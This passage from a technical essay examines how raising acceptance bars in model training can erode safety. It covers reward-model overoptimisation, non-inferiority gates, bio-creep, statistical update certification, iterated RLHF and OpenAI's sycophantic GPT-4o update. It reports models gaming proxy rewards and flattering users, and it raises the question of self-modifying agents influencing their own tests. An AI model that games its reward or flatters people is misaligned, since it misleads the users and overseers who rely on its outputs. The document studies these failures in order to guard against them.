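Selecting for the wrong thing can also lower the quality that a score is supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human ratings, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. ReST's gap between reward and human ratings may be a mild case of the same problem.

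They fitted simple curves to the gold reward, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means writing $n$ answers and taking the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

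Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and both average zero, then the expected quality of an output with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise and quality vary equally, half of every gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attributed most of the fall in quality to outputs unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a reward model trained on ordinary answers might learn that longer is better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

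A rare flaw in the score can have the same effect. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is accurate except that one output in 10,000 gets 10 extra points, whatever its quality:

| Bar | Accepted outputs with the extra points | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.36 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Up to a bar of 3, the flaw hardly matters. By 5, excellent outputs are so rare that the error has raised the score of nearly everything accepted, and average quality has fallen back to its starting level. Because this flaw always adds exactly 10 points, a bar far above 10 would select for quality again. Raising the bar would not restore quality if the error were heavy-tailed, because there would always be larger errors to select.

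Kwa and colleagues modelled optimisation as accepting only outputs whose proxy score reaches a threshold, as an acceptance bar does. They proved that when the proxy's error is independent of true quality, the effect of raising the threshold depends on the error's tail. If the tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality returns to its original level as the threshold rises. If the tail is light enough, average quality grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. The scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But they thought that real errors probably depend on quality, so the light-tailed result may not apply.

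Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed for that dependence. If quality and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, average quality above a high bar $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m$$

This is the selection formula again, with true quality in place of safety. They assumed that quality varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point on the bar lowers average quality by a quarter of a point. They also built a heavy-tailed example in which large errors mostly occur in poor outputs, so quality falls towards its minimum as the bar rises. In that example, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. Light tails therefore don't rule out such a fall unless the errors are also independent of quality.

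A better reward model can support a higher bar. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the true gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$ or $K$, whichever was smaller, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence. Moving the policy much further than $\log M$ nats therefore risks over-optimisation for no further gain. In their theoretical model, the gain cannot exceed

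$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2fM)\}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Since a filter moves the distribution by $-\log q$ nats, this limit stops rising once $q$ falls below $1/(1 + 2fM)$. If $f$ is 1%, a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons justifies keeping no fewer than one answer in 21. With 100,000 comparisons, the figure is one in 2,001. Real reward models won't match these numbers exactly, but a developer who keeps raising the bar without collecting new judgements will eventually be selecting for errors. Retraining the reward model helps, although Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, still found some over-optimisation after four rounds.

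All these results concern whatever the gold score or "true quality" includes. They apply to safety only if the proxy is meant to measure safety and measures it inaccurately.

### Properties the score leaves out

Often the score does not include safety at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that maximises a score covering only some of the properties people value. Its theorem assumes that every property, including those the score omits, has a minimum value and uses some of a shared, limited resource. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted property will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could raise its score by lowering an omitted property slightly and using the freed resources to increase a property in the score.

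Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. Suppose the score includes only revenue and engagement, no property can fall below zero, and each pair stays equal throughout:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
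|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because revenue and engagement are low. After the midway point, each further gain in the score requires giving up more than it is worth. The total therefore rises and then falls, as the gold reward did, although here the score measures revenue and engagement perfectly.

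The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted property can fall far enough. When the first condition holds, optimisation can push total value below any given level, provided the omitted property's minimum is low enough.

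Meeting an acceptance bar is less demanding than maximising the score. In the example, a bar of 10 still allows diversity and well-being to be 5 each, while a bar of 12 allows 3.7 each and a bar of 14 allows only 1 each. The bar does not require them to fall below those levels, but nothing in the score prevents it.

The argument fails without the resource assumption. Suppose revenue and engagement share one budget, and diversity and well-being share another. Lowering diversity then frees no resources that could raise the score, so a system that maximises the score gains nothing by doing it. Diversity might still fall by accident, since a fall wouldn't lower the score either.

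Whether safety and performance share a resource in language models probably depends on the task. A model cannot both fully answer a harmful request and refuse it, so a score that rewards full answers to every request conflicts directly with safety. Solving equations doesn't conflict with refusing to help with a crime in this way, though the two might still compete for a small model's limited capacity. The LoRA results suggest that some apparent conflicts come from the training method.

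Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the loss even when resources are limited. The first is to have the system keep every property the score omits constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. The second is for people to keep changing the score to cover whichever properties currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, those are revenue and engagement at the start, but all four properties are equally valuable at the midway point, when people should stop the system or change the score. The second method assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

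Including a property in the score is not always enough, because the score can give it the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage can cause severe failure. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 points per step. If waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5 points per step, a system that maximises its average reward will never go on to the goal.

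### When a higher bar should cost nothing

A higher model gate does not reduce safety if the safest model that passed the old gate also passes the new one and the developer chooses it. The developer must still make that choice, because less safe models can also pass a gate based only on performance. If no existing model passes, the developer has to train one that performs better. This need not reduce safety either, as long as the current model is inside the safety-performance frontier and the training method improves performance without weakening safety.

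For a stricter output filter not to lower safety, the newly rejected outputs must be no safer, on average, than those that remain. Training on the remaining outputs must also leave the model no less safe than training on the larger set would have, since what a model learns can differ from the examples it sees. If rare failures matter more than the average, the developer can limit how strict the filter becomes. For example, if 0.1% of outputs are unsafe and the developer tolerates at most 1% among the accepted ones, the filter must accept at least 10% of outputs to stay within that limit even if every unsafe output passes. The filter could be stricter if a separate check removed every unsafe output, including the failures that a stricter performance filter tends to select.

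If the score is a proxy for something that includes safety, the bar must stay in the range where the proxy is accurate, and the developer needs new judgements to extend that range. If the score leaves safety out, safety needs its own protection during training unless it doesn't compete with performance for anything scarce. Some methods protect it with a penalty that grows automatically whenever safety falls below a set level.

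A higher bar cannot lower safety if it rejects no additional outputs. This is the case with ReST-EM, which scores outputs only as right or wrong, and when the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 but every output already scores above 0.9.

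## Deciding whether a new model replaces the old one

A model gate can protect safety directly by testing it alongside performance. A standard rule from drug trials accepts a candidate that beats a reference on at least one measure and isn't much worse on any other. The largest loss the gate allows on a measure is the *non-inferiority margin*. If the reference scores $m_k$ on measure $k$, the candidate scores $m_k'$ and the margin is $\varepsilon_k$, the gate requires

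$$m_k' \ge m_k - \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k' > m_k \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

Suppose the current model solves 70% of coding tasks and refuses 97% of harmful requests, and the margin allows a drop of one point on either measure. A candidate that scores 74% and 96.2% passes, but one that scores 80% and 95.5% fails because its refusal rate drops by 1.5 points, despite its larger gain in coding. Without a margin, nearly every update would fail because of a trivial loss on one of many measures.

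The rule doesn't specify which model to use as the reference, and the latest release is an obvious choice. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between releases. Google, for example, reports how Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety scores differ from Gemini 3 Pro's. What companies report may differ from what their gates require.

### How small losses add up

If each release may refuse one percentage point fewer harmful requests than the last, a model's refusal rate can fall from 97% to 87% after ten releases, even though every release passed, and the share of harmful requests it answers would rise from 3% to 13%. In general, if the gate compares each release only with its predecessor and allows a drop of $\varepsilon$, the refusal rate can fall by $n\varepsilon$ over $n$ releases. If the gate compared every candidate with the original model, the total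 drop could never exceed $\varepsilon$.

Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. The name comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last approved one. It can happen even if every update brings a real gain. Suppose the margin is five points, and each candidate loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, with the two measures taking turns:

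| Version | Measure A | Measure B | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00 | 80.00 | |
| 1 | 77.50 | 81.25 | A falls, B rises |
| 2 | 78.75 | 78.75 | A rises, B falls |
| 3 | 76.25 | 80.00 | A falls, B rises |
| 4 | 77.50 | 77.50 | A rises, B falls |

Every version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but version 2 is already worse than version 0 on both measures.

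### Choosing the reference model

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this pattern in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, but was considering letting manufacturers update their software under rules agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues wanted to know which rules would be safe. Their simulated software diagnosed a condition, and they measured its *sensitivity* (the share of people with the condition that it identifies) and its *specificity* (the share of people without the condition that it clears). The margin was 0.05 for both measures.

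Each simulation ran 50 times with several approval policies. One policy compared each candidate with the first approved model, and another compared it with the most recently approved one. A stricter policy required each candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.

In one simulation, candidates slowly worsened over 200 time steps in the alternating pattern above. In another, they improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved every ten steps, up to step 100. The approved models ended with these scores:

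| Policy | Slowly worsening candidates: specificity / sensitivity | Alternating candidates: specificity / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| Compare with the latest model | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Compare with all approved models | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

When candidates slowly worsened, comparing them with the latest model lowered each measure by about seven points. About nine updates per run passed under that policy, compared with about one under the strict policy. Comparing candidates with the first model worked almost as well as the strict policy, because a fixed reference doesn't fall when later models get worse.

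A fixed reference also doesn't rise as the software improves. In the alternating simulation, the first model scored 0.697, so a candidate scoring 0.749 still looked like a clear improvement even after earlier versions had reached about 0.80. The fixed-reference policy approved about 42 updates, good and bad, and the software lost roughly half of its gains. Comparing candidates with the latest model worked well here, apparently because the candidates that made the software worse did so on both measures, and the policy required an improvement on at least one. That policy is weakest when each loss comes with a gain, as it would in a tradeoff between performance and safety.

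Neither a fixed nor a moving reference is therefore safe on its own. Comparing each candidate with all approved models solves both problems, because no measure can then fall more than one margin below the best level that any approved model has reached:

$$m_k^{\text{new}} \ge \max_{j}\, m_k^{(j)} - \varepsilon_k$$

where $j$ runs over the approved models. The number of releases doesn't appear in this limit.

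Feng and colleagues decided in advance how the candidates would change, so their simulations show which candidates a gate lets through but not whether training produces such candidates. Real model families seem closer to the alternating case than to steady decline. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, with the largest rises in Grok (22.8 points) and GPT (14.9 points). *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models but less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

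In the GPT family, the success rate of attacks rose by 18% for prompts that included images but fell by 4% for text-only prompts. A gate that tested only text would have recorded an improvement. Neither comparison shows what gates the companies used or why safety changed.

### The cost of a strict gate

A strict gate takes longer to approve good updates. Feng and colleagues measured this delay by averaging the scores of the model in use over each simulation run. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing dataset. In another, each candidate was 4% better than the current model on both measures.

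| Policy | Growing dataset: average specificity / sensitivity | Large improvements: average specificity / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.928 / 0.922 | 0.790 / 0.790 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.884 / 0.845 | 0.778 / 0.779 |
| Compare with the latest model | 0.879 / 0.840 | 0.770 / 0.771 |
| Compare with all approved models | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.753 / 0.753 |
| Never update | 0.688 / 0.574 | 0.682 / 0.682 |

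The strict policy averaged about two points less than comparing candidates with the latest model. With the growing dataset, it averaged 7 to 10 points less than approving everything. Every policy that allowed updates had reached nearly the same scores by the end of these runs, so the strict policy only delayed the gains. When candidates slowly worsened, it averaged about two points more than comparing them with the latest model.

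The extra comparisons probably explain only part of the delay. The single-reference policies allowed a 5% chance of error in each test. The strict policy's limit of 0.2 bad approvals, spread evenly over 15 candidates, would allow only about 1.3% each, so a good candidate needed stronger evidence to pass.

The strict policy also relies on the better model staying better after the test. Feng and colleagues tested candidates that were worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. The strict policy approved some of them and ended at 0.632 and 0.633, compared with 0.772 and 0.773 for never updating. A safety gate could fail in the same way if attackers change their methods after the test. Feng and colleagues suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

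### Acceptance by luck

Even with the right reference, a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher, will accept some candidates by luck. A candidate exactly as good as the current model will pass nearly half the time.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens. Small language models solved math word problems while another model suggested changes to their instructions. The greedy gate kept a change if it raised the score on a set of 40 problems. If a model solves half of such problems, its score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a small difference is weak evidence that a change helped.

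When no large improvement was available, the gate accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, depending on the model. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those changes did not improve accuracy. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy over the run, while the largest lost nothing, even though none of its accepted changes helped. Each model had only three runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But a change that does not improve accuracy can still affect safety, so each unnecessary update adds risk.

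ZayxShawn's alternative works like a series of bets. The current and new versions answer the same problems, and the gate uses only those that exactly one version gets right. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of its total on the new version for each of these problems. The total grows by half if the new version is right and shrinks by half if the current one is. The gate accepts the new version once the total reaches 20 units. Eight wins in a row are enough, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, but one loss raises the requirement to ten wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks the total.

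### Proving that a candidate is safe enough

A safety gate can either reject a candidate only if a test shows that it is too harmful, or accept a candidate only if the test shows that any loss is within the margin. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows that these two rules can give opposite results when the test is noisy.

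In one example, a candidate is truly worse by 0.20 on a measure with a margin of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A gate that rejects only on proof of harm accepts this candidate 56% of the time. A gate that requires proof of non-inferiority accepts it less than 0.1% of the time. A smaller, noisier test makes the first gate easier to pass and the second harder.

Testing more measures can make a gate that checks for harm more likely to accept a worse model. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was better on 31 of 32 measures and worse by 0.022 on the other, just beyond the margin of 0.02. To avoid false alarms across so many tests, the gate that checked for harm required stronger evidence of harm on each measure, and it accepted the candidate in 99.7% of trials. The gate that required proof of non-inferiority accepted it in 2.6%. That gate needed no correction for the number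 of tests, because a bad candidate would have to pass on every measure, including the one where it was worse.

The harm in this simulation barely exceeded the margin, so accepting the candidate would have mattered little, but in the earlier example the loss was four times the margin. The stricter test also has a drawback. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on recognising handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there wasn't enough data to prove any candidate acceptable. How much data a safety test needs depends on the margin and on how rare the failures are.

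### An error budget for the whole sequence

When each decision has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of decisions. If a developer tests 20 useless candidates independently, the chance of accepting at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 candidates, it is over 99%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk across an entire sequence of changes. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for a trained model, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead.

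The developer first chooses a candidate model, using any available information, and freezes it. Before collecting new test results, the developer sets aside part of a fixed *error budget*, the total chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The old and new models then take the same fresh test. If the evidence of improvement is strong enough for that share of the budget, the new model replaces the old one. If not, the old model stays, and the developer can't reclaim the share.

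The shares must shrink so that their total never exceeds the budget. With a total budget of $\delta$, one possible share for test $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

In the sum of these shares, each negative term cancels the next positive one, so the total approaches $\delta$ but never exceeds it. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of one or more errors is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the developer has at least a 95% chance of never accepting a change that isn't an improvement, however many candidates it tests.

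This gate requires each new model to score strictly better than the last, with no non-inferiority margin, so small losses can't build up in the score being tested. Wu and colleagues note that a gate with a margin could allow a slight decline each time.

One experiment adjusted the settings of a program that estimates integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many test comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% chance of error in every test also accepted no such changes and needed slightly less testing, so the experiment supports careful testing more than a shared error budget.

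The budget reduced errors more clearly in simulations with artificial candidates. With it, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had an error, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test allowed 5%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect rather than harmful changes. It also rejected more good candidates and ended with lower scores, partly because later tests get smaller shares of the budget. A confirmation test of up to 512 observations had a 29% chance of detecting a small improvement at the 5% level, but under 5% on the tenth test of the budgeted sequence. Even the best possible test with that many observations would have detected it only 15% of the time at that point in the sequence.

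Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training an image classifier. The first candidate was correct on 3,941 test draws that the old model got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old model got right, so the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.43 points better during development, but on the fresh test the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the gate kept the existing model. This shows the procedure can work in real training, though two decisions are too few to measure its long-run error rate. Wu and colleagues don't count some of their earlier results as certified improvements, including apparent gains on another image task, because the evidence wasn't strong enough.

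Testing can take less work if the two models usually agree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that an input on which both give the same answer can't make one more accurate than the other. If they disagree on less than 1% of inputs, their accuracy can't differ by more than one percentage point, and the developer can establish this without knowing any correct answers. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. The method can also share one error budget across a sequence of updates. But it applies only when the answer alone determines the score, so it can't be used for the many chatbot safety tests in which a judge rates open-ended replies.

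### What the certificate does not cover

A certificate from a Statistical Gödel Machine covers only the score that the developer chose. If that score measures coding ability, each accepted model could be better at coding but less safe than the last, and the guarantee would still hold. Adding safety to the score doesn't necessarily prevent this, because gains in performance can outweigh losses in safety. If the score averaged the two, and each update gained 5 points on performance and lost 3 on safety, 10 updates would raise the score by 10 points and lower safety by 30.

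Wu and colleagues state several other limits. The guarantee concerns average scores, so it doesn't cover rare catastrophic failures. It depends on fresh test data and on an evaluator that the system can't modify, and it may stop holding if the model's inputs change. It also doesn't ensure progress, since a gate can avoid bad approvals by rejecting everything.

The conditions are particularly hard to meet for a system that generates its own training data or helps judge its own work. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built on this gate for software agents that modify themselves, and treats as an open question whether the guarantee holds when an agent influences its own test data. Sengupta left this gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so those experiments provide little evidence of how well it works.

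### Combining several limits

A gate can set a separate condition for each thing the developer wants to protect, instead of combining everything into one score. The gate in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a large enough gain on tasks that the agent failed and limits the average change on tasks that it already solved. The gain must also outweigh the largest loss that this limit allows, after accounting for measurement error. When these conditions hold at every update, the guaranteed gains add up.

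This rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and the gate allows an average change of 0.05 on the other 70%. The possible loss is $0.7 \times 0.05$, or 3.5 points, so fixing failed tasks must add more than 3.5 points. If the agent fails only 3% of its tasks, the possible loss is 4.85 points, but fixing every failure would add only 3 points. The gate would reject even a perfect candidate unless the developer tightened the limit or measured the candidate's actual losses. The rule also protects only the overall average, so large gains on ordinary tasks could make up for losses on a few safety-critical ones.

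*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a gate with explicit safety conditions. A new version must improve performance by a set amount, reach a fixed minimum safety score and add no more than a set amount of risk compared with the current version. It must not give itself unapproved permissions or change the tests or thresholds, and the developer must be able to restore the old version. The paper doesn't include an implementation, so there is no evidence yet of how well the gate works.

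The limit on added risk prevents a sudden large loss of safety, and the minimum absolute safety score keeps small losses from adding up indefinitely. Safety can still decline slowly until it reaches that minimum.

Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of harmful requests, and each of ten candidates performs better than the current model but refuses one point less. If the tests were perfectly accurate, three different safety rules would give these results:

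| Safety rule | Updates accepted | Final refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one point below the latest model | 10 | 89.5% |
| The same limit, plus a floor of 95% | 4 | 95.5% |
| No more than one point below the best approved model | 1 | 98.5% |

With the last rule, performance stops improving after one update, until the developer finds a way to raise it without losing more safety.

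## Repeated training on human and model judgements

A gate can protect safety only if the developer can score safety. These scores often come from human or model judges, and developers collect new judgements as the model improves. The bar then depends on which answers the judges compare and whether their standards change.

### How repeated RLHF raises the bar

When developers repeat RLHF, the policy from one round writes the pairs of answers that judges compare in the next. As the model improves, an answer that used to win most comparisons can start to lose most of them, even though the judges are no stricter. In the preference formula, an answer that scores 1 beats an answer that scores 0 about 73% of the time, but it beats one that scores 2 only 27% of the time and one that scores 3 only 12% of the time.

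Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, began repeating RLHF partly because reward models were unreliable at high scores. The early data contained few excellent answers, so a reward model could learn little about what separates excellent from good. New rounds supplied more excellent answers, but these were also harder to judge. Guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time. The final reward model matched them 74% of the time on answers from early models, 70% on answers from rejection sampling and 67% on answers from models that had already been through RLHF.

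Fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Bai and colleagues trained one 52-billion-parameter model on about 44,000 comparisons of early answers and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second model, though the experiment covered only helpfulness.

A comparison can teach a reward model only about qualities in which the two answers differ. If both answers refuse to explain how to make a weapon, the judge's choice between them carries no information about refusing. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons could therefore fail to learn a standard that every answer already meets. This could matter for safety because the more helpful answer is sometimes the more harmful one. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained only on helpfulness picked the less harmful of two replies far less often than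 chance would predict. Larger reward models were better at learning from a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeating RLHF fixes over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million in most experiments and 160 million in the others. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy on those choices and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds, and one with four.

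Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances if each round restarted from the original policy. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy's scores and the judge's remained after four.

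The averages did not show all of that gap. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full spread of the proxy's scores with that of the judge's. In every round, the two spreads diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, fastest in the first round. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, so errors among those answers can do more damage than the average suggests.

The best results came from training each proxy on the pooled comparisons from every round so far. Much of the advantage probably came from having more data, up to four times as much by the last round, since training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds worked only slightly better than training on the newest comparisons alone. But training on the newest comparisons alone gave much better results than the first round with no increase in data, so using fresh comparisons also helped. Combining reward models from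 different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the proxies were small, though it worked better with larger proxies.

The starting policy also mattered. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which would leave fewer good answers for training to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy improved scores steadily on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Fresh judgements can therefore improve a reward model without repairing a policy damaged by an earlier reward model.

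These experiments measured a general preference score, not safety. The simulated judge was also correct by definition, so the results show a proxy's errors shrinking but cannot reveal the judges' own errors.

### A stricter first stage

Developers often train on fixed preference data before training on new outputs. One common method, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy near its starting point. A high $\beta$ might seem safer, since the policy should then enter the next stage writing the kind of answers that the reward model can score reliably.

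Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then optimised each version against a group of three small reward models while testing its accuracy on school mathematics problems. They divided reward and accuracy by their starting values and measured damage as the total amount by which reward exceeded accuracy over the run. The damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the strictest first stage led to the most damage.

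The result is fragile. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The same $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in more than their first stage. Accuracy was ahead of reward most of the time, and the damage measure ignores those periods. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests one of the starting values was almost zero.

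The paper's explanation also conflicts with its measurements. The explanation is that strict training makes answers less varied, which leads to errors the policy can exploit. But variety was nearly the same in all three models after the first stage, and it rose slightly in the strictest model during the second. That model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers were, although they should have been further away if the explanation were right. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. The study is a good reason to test whether a cautious start protects later training, but only weak evidence that a cautious start harms it.

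### When judges share a blind spot

The evidence on repeated judgements could mean that each round corrects the last reward model's errors. If a model learns to pad its answers, judges notice the padding, and the next reward model penalises it. The evidence could also mean that new judgements move the errors to whatever the judges miss. If judges enjoy flattery without recognising it, a more accurate reward model will match their taste for flattery more closely, and continued preference training may amplify the flattery.

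The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits the second reading. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024, usually by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update changed how it used user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

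The update did well on the offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to approval from users in the small trial than to the testers' doubts.

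The trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get. A model that had learned to flatter people would tend to do well on both the trial and the reward signal.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

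### Judges who change their standards

People also revise their standards while judging, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call *criteria drift*. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine industry practitioners grade a model's work, which was usually to extract the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. When participants saw new kinds of mistake, they added criteria, which raises the acceptance bar.

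Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria to suit the model's behaviour. Two of them at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to lower the bar and require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also gave some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes reflect a real shift in standards or a response to the particular outputs people see. In repeated RLHF, judges see the outputs of one changing model, so they could gradually come to accept its tendencies.

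Developers deliberately change the standards that automated judges apply. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a policy against each other, so that the criteria become finer as the policy improves. *ARCO* (2026), which trains agents on tasks with many steps, updates the evaluator on the same attempts as the policy. For the first few passes through the data, it rewards the policy only for the final outcome, which gives the evaluator time to catch up. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer, depending on how informative the rewards are.

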